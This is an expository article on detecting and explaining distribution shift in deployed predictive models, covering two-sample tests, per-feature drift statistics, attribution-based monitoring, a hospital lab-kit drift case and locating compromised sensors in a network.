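# Explaining and localizing distribution shift: which features, relationships or subgroups changed

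## What a shift test reports and what it leaves open

Distribution shift is any difference between two bodies of data that people would like to treat as alike, most often the data they used to build a predictive model and the data they now run it on. The older data come from a source distribution and the newer data from a target distribution. A distribution describes which values occur and how often, both singly and in combination. Shift is common because patients get older, laboratories replace machines and sensors wear out, but the model keeps returning predictions without an error message. Many organizations therefore run software that compares each month's data with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

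When a shift test raises an alarm, an operator must decide whether to retrain the model, repair a data feed, stop using the model for some patients, or do nothing. Kulinski and Inouye (2023) point out in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* that most earlier work on detection assumed a human could understand and handle whatever shift a detector found. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that knowing the data changed is not enough to act well.

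### The two-sample test

Most such alarms come from a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the source distribution p equals the target distribution q, and the alternative is that they differ. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses this setup to compare shift detectors on image data. The software computes a distance between the source and target samples, then estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce. One common way is to pool the samples, then repeatedly shuffle the "source" and "target" labels and recompute the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. If it falls below a preset threshold, usually 0.05, the operator rejects the null hypothesis.

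A p-value of 0.001 means that, if nothing had changed, a gap at least this wide would turn up about once in a thousand comparisons. It is not the probability that nothing changed. The alternative hypothesis covers every possible difference, such as a drifting blood value, an influx of patients from a new clinic, a column in the wrong unit, or two symptoms that used to occur together and no longer do. Any of these can produce the same small p-value, so a rejection doesn't identify which feature or group changed, or why.

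The p-value from a shift test doesn't measure the size of the change. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, built one pair of synthetic datasets with a small local difference and another with a broad one. A classifier-based test gave p = 0.012 for both pairs, and a kernel test gave 0.016 for both. The p-values matched because the number of shuffles sets a minimum p-value for each test, and both pairs had reached it.

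The threshold also sets the false-alarm risk for a single test, not a series of tests. An operator who runs twelve independent monthly tests at 0.05 on data that never change has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. For monitors that run continuously, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) simulates an unchanged stream and chooses the threshold that keeps the false-alarm risk at 5% for the whole run.

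### Covariate, outcome and prevalence shift

Let X stand for a patient's features and Y for the outcome that a model predicts. The marginal distribution P(X) describes the features alone. The conditional distribution P(Y|X) describes the outcome among patients with given features. Together they make up the whole, and one can split the whole in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Outcome shift is a change in P(Y|X). Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for studying shift in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give hospital examples of all three. New patient demographics can cause covariate shift, a new treatment that alters the course of a disease can cause outcome shift, and the seasons can cause prevalence shift.

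Suppose a hospital's training data cover 1,000 patients. Of the 320 with fever, 160 have flu; of the 680 without fever, 40 do. A model that predicts flu only for patients with fever is right for 80% of patients. The data could then shift in three ways. In a covariate shift, a neighbouring clinic starts sending its feverish patients to the hospital. In a prevalence shift, winter comes and flu cases double. In an outcome shift, a vaccination campaign makes flu rarer among feverish patients, while another virus keeps fever as common as before.

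| | Patients with fever | Flu among the feverish | Flu overall | Fever among flu patients | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 32% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 44% | 50% | 25% | 87% | 75% |
| Prevalence shift | 44% | 73% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome shift | 32% | 25% | 12% | 67% | 72% |

The model does worst in the outcome-shift row, but a test on the inputs cannot detect that shift because the share of patients with fever has not changed. Under covariate shift, flu is exactly as likely as before for any given patient, but accuracy drops because the hospital has more patients with fever, for whom the model is right only half the time. Winter changes only P(Y) when the joint distribution is split into P(Y) and P(X|Y), but it changes both parts when the distribution is split into P(X) and P(Y|X).

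The kinds of shift can also overlap. If fever and flu always went together, a rise in both would count as covariate shift and as prevalence shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates the two by requiring, in its definition of covariate shift, that P(X|Y) also changes.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier, a model trained to tell source data points from target data points, can serve as a two-sample test that yields more than a p-value. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the analyst splits both datasets in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and measures its accuracy on the second. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance, so accuracy significantly above 50% on the held-out halves indicates that the distributions differ.

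Accuracy also measures the size of the shift. Doubling the best possible classifier's margin over 50% gives the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. In the hospital example, where fever rises from 32% to 44%, the best available rule labels every feverish patient "target" and everyone else "source". It is right 56% of the time, so the distance is 0.12. Lu and colleagues applied this to road tests of one fixed version of a self-driving system. Their classifier reached 53.3% between weeks in the same region and 66.5% between regions in the same week, which gives distances of about 0.07 and 0.33. These are lower bounds, since a better classifier might be more accurate.

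The output for each single point is the most useful part for an operator. With equal amounts of source and target data, it estimates q/(p + q), so a value of 0.9 means that points like this one are about nine times as common in the target data as in the source. Sorting by this value puts the points that look most overrepresented in the target data first. Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test parts are supposedly a random split. Their tests flagged a shift, and many of the top-ranked images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference is barely visible and did not harm the digit classifier.

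A person had to look at the images to conclude that the sixes lean. Lu and colleagues automated a little more of this step by averaging the classifier's output over each scene's nearest neighbours and marking the regions where the average differed from one half. The differences they found included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down. But the regions depended heavily on how they had encoded the scenes. They found these regions with 64 numbers per scene, fragments that hardly overlapped with them with 10, and no regions with 128. The global test rejected "same distribution" every time, so the finding that something had changed was much more robust than the finding of where.

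Domain classifiers also need a lot of data. In *Failing Loudly*, the classifier detected 21% of the simulated shifts with 100 new examples and 67% with 10,000, while the best method detected 47% and 79%. Like any other test on inputs, a classifier given only the inputs cannot detect a shift that changes only the outcomes.

### Four questions

An operator with a ranked list of points that look new could take it as an answer to any of four questions: which variables changed, which subgroups changed, whether the model got worse, and what happened in the world. Answering one of these questions can easily leave the others open. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes between detecting a change, measuring it, locating it in the data and explaining it.

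Tests on separate features compare marginal distributions, so they can miss a change or report one change as several. Suppose half of all patients have fever and half have a cough, and the two used to occur in the same patients but now never do. Both marginals are unchanged, so the tests miss the shift. Hinder and colleagues note that a shift can lie wholly in such correlations, where people have almost no chance of spotting it unaided, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues complain that routine data checks in health care cover one variable at a time. The tests can also report several changes when a hospital's patients simply get older, because blood pressure, kidney values and the number of prescriptions all shift, although nothing is different for a patient of any given age.

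Sometimes a shift can be described more briefly in terms of subgroups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat the population as a mixture of groups and let only the proportions change. For example, there might be twice as many dialysis patients, all much like the earlier ones. But the group that grew may not be the one for which the model gets worse. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts unplanned readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole loss falls on one patient in ten, accuracy for those patients has dropped by twenty points.

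There is good evidence that the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether a model got worse. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, took a model that recognizes tumours in tissue images and used three hospitals with the same type of scanner as the reference. They then ran the model unaltered on images from two hospitals with other scanners. By two common distance measures, images from both new hospitals were about 25 times further from the reference than ordinary batches of reference images are. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one) fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By a third measure, the hospital where AUC rose had the larger shift, roughly 270 times that of ordinary reference batches, compared with 130 at the hospital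 where it fell.

An operator who wants to know whether a shift is harmful needs at least a few outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining correct labels for the points that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and checking the model on those. In their experiments this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 samples, though they concede that having someone available who can label correctly is a strong assumption. Without this check, staff can also receive alarms about negligible shifts and grow tired of them, so Singh and colleagues ask experts to set in advance the smallest group and the smallest loss that warrant an alarm.

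A shift test also leaves the cause open. In Kulinski and Inouye's example, a fall in monthly sales could come from a temporary supply problem or a lasting change in what customers want. These causes call for opposite responses but might look identical in the sales records. Kulinski and Inouye warn that their own explanations probably show only correlations, though readers may take them as causal.

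### Why an explanation is not unique

Even a single question about a shift usually has many answers that fit the data. Babbar and colleagues say there are infinitely many ways to examine the difference between two datasets, and they limit themselves to a small set of tools that should be enough in most cases.

Suppose the source data contain two patients, aged 40 and 60, and the target data contain two patients, aged 50 and 70. Perhaps everyone got ten years older, or perhaps the 40-year-old became 70 and the 60-year-old became 50. Both rules turn the first dataset exactly into the second. Kulinski and Inouye prove the general point with two round, bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at μ₁ and μ₂. Any rule of the form T(x) = μ₂ + R(x − μ₁), where R is a rotation, maps the first cloud exactly onto the second, and there are infinitely many rotations. To choose among such rules, or transport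 maps, they assume that points moved as little as possible. For the two patients, the squared age changes add up to 10² + 10² = 200 under the first rule and 30² + 10² = 1,000 under the second, so the assumption favours the first rule. They defend the assumption as a kind of Occam's razor, which seems fair, but it isn't evidence that any patient aged ten years, since the two datasets may well describe four different people.

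In many deployments the true labels arrive late or never, which makes the problem worse. An operator at the example hospital would then know only that fever rose from 32% to 44%. The clinic's referrals could explain the rise, in which case accuracy has fallen to 75%, but so could winter, in which case accuracy is unchanged. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity is general. Without assumptions about the classifier, one can work out its accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). Any method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong in some cases of prevalence shift, and vice versa.

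One solution is to assume that little changed. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) let the outcome and a few features shift together, and assume that the distribution of all other features given those stays the same. In their example, a company's customers leave more often in some states and less often in others, but within each state, the customers who leave look the same as before, and so do those who stay. If these unchanged distributions differ enough between outcomes, only one target distribution fits the unlabelled data. This is no longer guaranteed once more than half of the features may have shifted.

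Another way is to use causal knowledge. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. They split the joint distribution into causal mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes, and attribute the change to the mechanisms that differ. In the hospital example, the graph has an arrow from flu to fever, so the right split is P(Y) P(X|Y), and the winter shift is a single change in how common flu is. If the arrow were drawn the other way, the same records would show two changes, one in how common fever is and one in how likely a patient with a given fever status is to have flu.

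## A blood-test value that drifted in a hospitalization model

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model combines many decision trees and predicts each patient's risk of hospitalization over the next year from 48 features, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory values. A supplement to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's history. The paper proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical model.

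Clalit trained the model on data from 2018, tested it on data from 2019, and monitored its inputs after deployment. In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged one input, the patient's most recent value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. An investigation traced the shift to a centralized switch in March to a new LDH testing kit. The distribution kept drifting for 18 months, probably because a patient's result from the old kit remains in the data until the patient is tested again.

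To measure the effect, the team reran the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted LDH values. By the end, the uncorrected drift would have changed the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%.

Noori and colleagues describe errors of this kind as clinically meaningful, which seems to overstate their importance. A patient whose predicted risk goes from 12.0% to 12.1% will usually keep much the same place in the queue for a nurse. The errors may matter more for the 1% of patients whose scores moved by more than a point, but Noori and colleagues don't report anyone whose follow-up would have changed. They also say that the same drift in a more important feature could have affected the final score, which suggests that the effect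 here was small.

The rerun is the most useful part of the case for an operator because it measured the drift as a change in predicted risk and needed no outcome data. The team could do it only because they already knew the cause and could correct for it. The rerun measured how far the predictions moved, but not how much less accurate they became.

A new kit can cause more than one of the usual kinds of shift at once. P(X) changed because the recorded LDH values changed. If the new kit reads higher, a patient with a recorded value of 250 is now healthier than a patient with that value used to be, so P(Y|X) changed as well, even if nobody's health did. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give a similar example from banking in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. When a new lender looks up everyone's credit record for marketing, every potential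 customer looks riskier because the model counts recent enquiries. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that stability checks cannot distinguish a change in the population from a change in the measurement, so someone has to investigate.

### Testing one feature at a time

Noori and colleagues do not name the test behind Clalit's alarm. The usual method is to compare each feature's marginal distribution in the source and target data. For a numerical feature such as LDH, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(x) be the share of source patients with a value of x or lower, and G(x) the same share among target patients. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative curves:

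D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose 40% of patients used to have an LDH value of 180 or lower and now 31% do. The curves are 0.09 apart at 180, so D is at least 0.09. Hinder and colleagues explain that if nothing has changed, the values D takes by chance in large samples don't depend on the shape of the feature's distribution. Software can therefore use one formula to turn D into a p-value for any continuous feature, without shuffling labels.

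Banks mostly use a binned index instead, the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the feature into bins and compares the share of customers in each bin when the bank built the model, q, with the share now, P:

PSI = Σ (P − q) ln(P / q)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means substantial change. This rule is very lenient for a feature with two values. If half of the original customers were men, the index reaches 0.1 only when about 66% are men, and 0.25 when about 74% are.

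The rule also doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 with 100 new points and 0.009 with 1,000. This fits *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring periods with five detectors and found that PSI often gave false alarms with fewer than roughly 200 samples.

A model with 50 features needs 50 tests, and false alarms add up across features just as they do across months. At a threshold of 0.05, testing 50 independent features gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in a single round. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature's p-value is compared with 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round at 5% or less, even when features are correlated. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*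 (2025) uses the KS test with this correction as a baseline because the correction is simple and conservative. Even with the correction, the tests can't detect shifts that change only how features occur together.

### Significant but trivial gaps

When both samples contain n points, the smallest gap that a KS test finds significant at level α is approximately

D = √(ln(2/α) / n)

With 100,000 points per sample and α = 0.001, this gives √(7.6/100,000), or about 0.009. A feature therefore triggers an alarm if the share of patients below some value goes from 50% to 50.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes. It also shows the rise in average age that would produce each gap if ages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 years.

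| Points in each sample | Smallest significant gap | Rise in average age |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 6 weeks |

So the same alarm can mean that patients are 13 years older or six weeks older, depending on how much data the operator has. The correction for 50 features hardly helps, because at 100,000 points it raises the smallest significant gap only from 0.006 to 0.009.

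Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that built its credit-scoring model on 100,000 customers, half of them men, and now has another 100,000, of whom 50.5% are men. A KS test gives p = 0.0015. (A smaller gap can be significant here than in the table because they treat the original shares as exact and test a single feature.) They propose dividing the difference by the feature's standard deviation, which gives an effect size that doesn't depend on the sample size. Here it is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, while the usual threshold for practical significance is 0.3. The PSI is 0.0001.

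*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, found that engineers complained most often about alerts for models that were performing adequately. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) reports that engineers at Meta silenced one data check because it raised too many false alarms, and eventually abandoned it.

One remedy is to build a tolerance into the test. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a tool that assesses how likely the new data are to come from a distribution within a distance ε of the old one, though someone still has to choose ε.

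Other tools report distances instead of p-values. *dashi*, a library for health data by Fernández-Narro and colleagues, computes the Jensen-Shannon distance between batches of data. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The library also draws each month as a point on a map, where a sudden change appears as a jump and a seasonal pattern as a loop. A separate module trains simple models on each batch and tests them on the others to see whether the shift hurts prediction. This test requires outcomes, and the shift may affect these simple models differently from the model in use.

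MMC+, a monitor for medical images by Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, combines distances for the image, the model's output and recorded details of the scan. It subtracts the distance between random subsets of the reference data, so that ordinary sampling noise doesn't count as drift. On 90,581 chest X-ray studies from one Boston hospital, KS and chi-square tests with a Bonferroni correction regularly raised alarms when nothing substantial had changed. MMC+ stayed low until the pandemic arrived in March 2020, then rose and remained high. (Several of the authors work for Microsoft, which has a patent application covering parts of the method.)

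Even with this steadier signal, high drift did not reliably mean a worse model. After drift rose, the model got better at detecting some conditions and worse at others. Performance fell most for enlarged hearts, plausibly because the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%, and hearts look larger in such images. Unlike the LDH drift, this shift in a single feature probably did affect performance, though the evidence is only that the shift and the decline came at about the same time.

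### Testing how the model uses its inputs

An effect size measures how far a feature moved, but a large move is harmless if the model barely uses the feature. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare the model's feature attributions. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among that patient's features. To calculate these values, one reveals the features to the model one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

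For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature j is

Sⱼ = aⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's weight and μⱼ its average in the reference data. Suppose each unit of LDH adds 0.01 percentage points of risk and a new kit reads 20 units higher. Each new reading then carries an attribution 0.2 points higher. With a weight of 0.2 instead, the same kit would add 4 points. This is the arithmetic behind the remark about a more important feature at Clalit.

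The detector works in four steps:

1. Calculate attributions for held-out data from the source.
2. Calculate them for the new data, using the same model.
3. Train a domain classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. If it does better than chance, inspect its coefficients to see which features' attributions changed.

None of this requires outcomes. In one synthetic test, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 points with two uncorrelated features and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was the product of the two features plus a little noise. KS tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 on the features, but below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ on their attributions. The attributions reveal the change because they divide the predicted product equally between the features, so each is about x₁x₂/2 and depends on both. Its average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation appears. In the linear model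 above, each attribution depends on only one feature, so a test on single attributions would miss the same change.

In another test, they shifted the values of a feature that had no bearing on the outcome. The KS test on the inputs detected the shift, while the tests on attributions and predictions did not. They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the model's attributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

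The method can still raise trivial alarms, because multiplying all the values by a nonzero constant doesn't change the KS gap. In the linear example, a KS test on LDH attributions gives the same p-value as a test on LDH itself, whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.2. Only a weight of zero prevents the alarm. An operator has to look at the change in the attributions in units of risk, as the Clalit team did for the predictions.

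A change in attributions can also be harmless. In a third synthetic example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the two features swap ranges, so that x₁ now runs from 1 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 1. This changes the distribution of the attributions, but the distribution of the predictions stays the same and the model is still correct.

Stable attributions don't guarantee safety either, at least when the monitor checks only their ranking. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to synthetic data, and a model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while its top five features stayed in the same order. They also disturbed age and race in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, yet age was not among the top five features before or after. This is weak evidence against Mougan and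 colleagues' detector, because a ranking discards most of what a full comparison of attributions would use. The rankings did change in other tests. Zafar and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off whenever any one of several monitors reacts, but it went off in every test they tabulated, including one in which AUC had not changed.

Like any other test on inputs alone, the method also misses outcome shift. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method can't predict a loss of performance. In one example from an earlier version of the work, by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), attributions do reveal an outcome shift, but only after a second model is trained on the new outcomes.

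Once outcomes are known, one can divide the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The overall error showed no visible change, but the share attributed to room 6 jumped. Plotting the share attributed to general anaesthesia over time exposed a temporary data fault that nobody had noticed. A procedure's duration is known the same day, but Clalit's model predicts hospitalization over a year, so the same plot could only be drawn a year later.

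## Finding compromised sensors in a network

Suppose an attacker takes over one vibration sensor in a network that guards a site and replays its readings from the day before. The replayed readings are genuine, so they have the right average, spread and shape, and a test on that sensor's marginal distribution detects no change. But when a truck passes, the neighbouring sensors report the vibration and the compromised one doesn't. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, use this mismatch to work out which sensor the attacker controls. An operator can then inspect or reset that sensor.

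Kulinski and colleagues assume that the attacker can see and control only some of the sensors, and so cannot invent readings that fit the rest of the network. The attacker can best avoid detection by reproducing how the captured sensors normally behave, considered apart from the rest of the network.

### Testing each sensor against the rest

Let xⱼ be the reading of sensor j and x₋ⱼ the readings of all the other sensors at the same moment. The null hypothesis for sensor j is that its conditional distribution has not changed:

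q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every x₋ⱼ

The alternative hypothesis is that the two sides differ for at least one combination of the other readings. The test therefore checks whether the rest of the network still predicts this sensor the way it used to. If the sensors are independent of each other, this is the same as the marginal test.

The size of the change is the expected conditional distance:

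γⱼ = E[φ(p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ))]

Here φ is any measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KS statistic, and the average is over the readings of the other sensors. The conditional distributions are hard to estimate because the other sensors almost never show exactly the same readings twice. One option is to collect the moments when their readings are nearly the same, and compare sensor j's values at those moments in the source and target data. In a large network, though, even the closest matches can have quite different readings.

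The other option is to fit a density model to each dataset, meaning a formula for how probable each combination of readings is. Kulinski and colleagues then compare the slopes of the two log densities in the direction of xⱼ. This slope is known as the score:

ψⱼ(x; p) = ∂ log p(x) / ∂xⱼ

γⱼ = Eₚ[(ψⱼ(x; p) − ψⱼ(x; q))²] + E_q[(ψⱼ(x; p) − ψⱼ(x; q))²]

The two terms are averages, one over the source data and one over the target data. The slope of the joint log density along xⱼ can test the conditional distribution of xⱼ because log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) equals log p(x) − log p(x₋ⱼ), and the last term doesn't contain xⱼ, so its slope in that direction is zero. A single gradient of the joint log density therefore contains the conditional slopes of all the sensors, so software can compute every sensor's statistic in one pass.

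Kulinski and colleagues set the thresholds by resampling from the pooled data. They raise an alarm if any sensor's statistic exceeds its Bonferroni-corrected threshold, and then name the sensor with the largest statistic.

### Three sensors, one of them replayed

In this example, three sensors have normally distributed readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. An attacker replaces sensor 1's readings with values drawn from the same distribution but independent of the other two sensors. The table shows how well the other two sensors predict each one before and after the attack.

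| | Prediction before | Prediction after | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (replayed) | 0.47x₂ + 0.47x₃, give or take 0.38 | 0, give or take 1 | 78.5 |
| Sensor 2 (intact) | 0.47x₁ + 0.47x₃, give or take 0.38 | 0.9x₃, give or take 0.44 | 20.7 |
| Sensor 3 (intact) | 0.47x₁ + 0.47x₂, give or take 0.38 | 0.9x₂, give or take 0.44 | 20.7 |

For a normal distribution, the score is the predicted value minus the actual reading, divided by the variance around the prediction. Suppose sensor 1 reads −1 while both others read 1. The source model predicts 0.95 with a variance of 0.147, which gives a score of 13.2. The target model predicts 0 with a variance of 1, which gives a score of 1. The squared difference between the two scores is about 149. Over all readings, the squared difference averages 5.8 in the source data and 72.7 in the target data, for a total of 78.5.

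The intact sensors fail the test too. Sensor 1 used to help predict sensor 2 and no longer does, so the conditional distribution of sensor 2 has changed even though nobody tampered with it. With enough data, all three tests reject. A rejection is therefore no evidence that anyone tampered with that particular sensor, so Kulinski and colleagues pick the sensor with the largest test statistic instead of listing every sensor that fails.

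Picking the sensor with the largest statistic doesn't always work. With only sensors 1 and 2 in the network, both statistics are 44.9, and nothing in the data indicates which sensor is compromised. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that the two-sensor case can't be decided without prior knowledge.

With three sensors, the method can flag the wrong one. If the attacker replays sensors 1 and 2 together, they still agree with each other, and only sensor 3 disagrees. The readings then have the same distribution as if the attacker had replayed sensor 3 alone. The intact sensor gets the 78.5, and the operator resets the only one that works. The same problem occurs in a network of any size, since replaying one group of sensors together looks just like replaying all the others together. Identifying the compromised sensors therefore requires assuming that the attacker controls the smaller group.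 Kulinski and colleagues warn that an attacker who changes several correlated sensors in a coordinated way could defeat the method, and that users might then feel safer than they are.

### How well it works in simulation

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors linked in four ways: every sensor to every other, in a ring, in a grid, and at random. They deliberately fitted a bell-curve model that didn't match the simulated readings, which pile up at both ends of their range. They controlled the difficulty through the mutual information between the attacked sensor and the rest, which measures how much knowing the other sensors' readings reduces uncertainty about the attacked sensor's. Assuming natural logarithms and bell-curve readings, a value of 0.2 means that the other sensors explain about a third of the attacked sensor's variance, and 0.01 means about 2%. The three-sensor example is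 far easier because the other sensors explain 85%.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged sensors that were compromised, and recall is the share of attacks in which the method raises an alarm and flags the compromised sensor.

| Mutual information | Score: precision | Score: recall | Nearest moments: precision | Nearest moments: recall | Marginal tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
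| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The marginal tests fail completely, as expected. At the hardest level, the nearest-moments version finds more attacks than the score does, but over half of its detections are false. Using the same Gaussian model with KS statistics instead of scores gives slightly lower recall and takes 1.4 seconds per test instead of 0.04. This difference matters because a live monitor has to repeat the test every few readings.

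Finding several compromised sensors is harder. With three compromised and a mutual information of 0.2, the score test detected a problem almost every time. About three quarters of the sensors it flagged were correct in the regular networks, but under half were correct in the random ones. Kulinski and colleagues also helped the method by giving it the number of sensors to flag. They sensibly describe this number as a budget for how many sensors someone can check.

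In the fully linked network, using more data also made the alarms less reliable but identified the compromised sensors more accurately. With a window of the latest 200 readings, 87% of alarms were right, but only 29% of the named sensors were correct. With 1,000 readings, the figures were 60% and 46%. For a stream, Kulinski and colleagues suggest starting with a window of 500 readings.

### Real readings that drift by themselves

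They then staged the same attack in three real datasets: energy use and indoor conditions in a house, gas sensors in a home, and COVID-19 deaths in nine US states and New York City. Half of the trials contained an attack on one randomly chosen feature.

With the ordinary thresholds, the method raised an alarm in every trial. On the energy data, 1.9% of the features it flagged were compromised, the same rate as if it had flagged all 26 features every time. This happened because temperature, humidity and the other features change from hour to hour, so any two successive stretches of data differ even without an attacker.

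Kulinski and colleagues tried to fix this by setting the thresholds using pairs of neighbouring stretches from clean data, so that only an unusually large change would count. For comparison, they also shuffled the time points, which removes the drift but keeps the relations between sensors. The table shows how often the corrected method named the right feature during an attack.

| Data | Time points shuffled | Original order |
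|---|---|---|
| Household energy | 96% | 1.3% |
| Gas sensors | 75% | 2.3% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 45% | 0% |

The method still performed poorly with a more flexible density model. On the energy data in their original order, this version detected 63% of the attacks, but only 55% of its alarms were correct, and random alarms would have been correct about 50% of the time because half of the trials contained an attack. It identified the right feature in fewer than 4% of attacks. The COVID-19 test may be unfairly hard, since Kulinski and colleagues filled in half-hourly values between daily counts, which makes neighbouring points depend on each other even more than real readings would. But the other two datasets are ordinary sensor logs, much like what an operator would have.

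So the shuffled results are best read as an upper limit, because they apply to a network whose normal behaviour doesn't change over time, and few real networks are like that. Kulinski and colleagues concede that telling a harmless shift from a hostile one is difficult, and sometimes impossible, without further assumptions. They suggest using models that predict each reading from earlier ones, but did not test any.

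### Removing features until the shift is gone

*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the shifted features as the smallest set C whose removal makes the remaining data look the same in the source and the target. In the three-sensor example, removing sensor 1 leaves sensors 2 and 3, which still have a correlation of 0.9, so the shift is gone. Removing sensor 2 leaves sensors 1 and 3, whose relationship still differs between the source and the target. C is therefore {sensor 1}, and this definition rules out the intact sensors without comparing the sizes of their statistics.

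Trying every possible set would take far too long with thousands of features. Their program, DataFix, takes a shortcut:

1. Train a domain classifier, here a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and use its accuracy on held-out data to estimate the total variation distance.
2. Rank the features by how much the trees rely on them.
3. Remove the top features. The larger the distance, the more of them go at once.
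4. Repeat until the distance falls to 0.02, half of the features are gone, or no feature stands out.
5. Look back over the whole run for the point where removing more features stopped helping much, and clear everything removed after it.

The last step is needed because the loop tends to remove a few uncorrupted features before it stops. Barrabés and colleagues also require that fewer than half of the features are corrupted. They show that if exactly half of the features lose their relation to the other half, but each half stays the same internally, the problem has no solution, as in the two-sensor problem.

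DataFix was tested on 12 datasets with 8 to 198,473 features. Up to a quarter of the features were corrupted, in ten different ways. Some corruptions changed the features' marginal distributions, for example by adding noise or flipping values. Others only shuffled a feature's values between rows, which left its marginal distribution unchanged. DataFix located the corrupted features better than the conditional tests and several standard feature-selection methods for nearly every kind of corruption. The methods that look at one feature at a time failed completely on shuffled values. On two simulated datasets where only correlations changed, the score test beat DataFix, but only when given the number of features to find.

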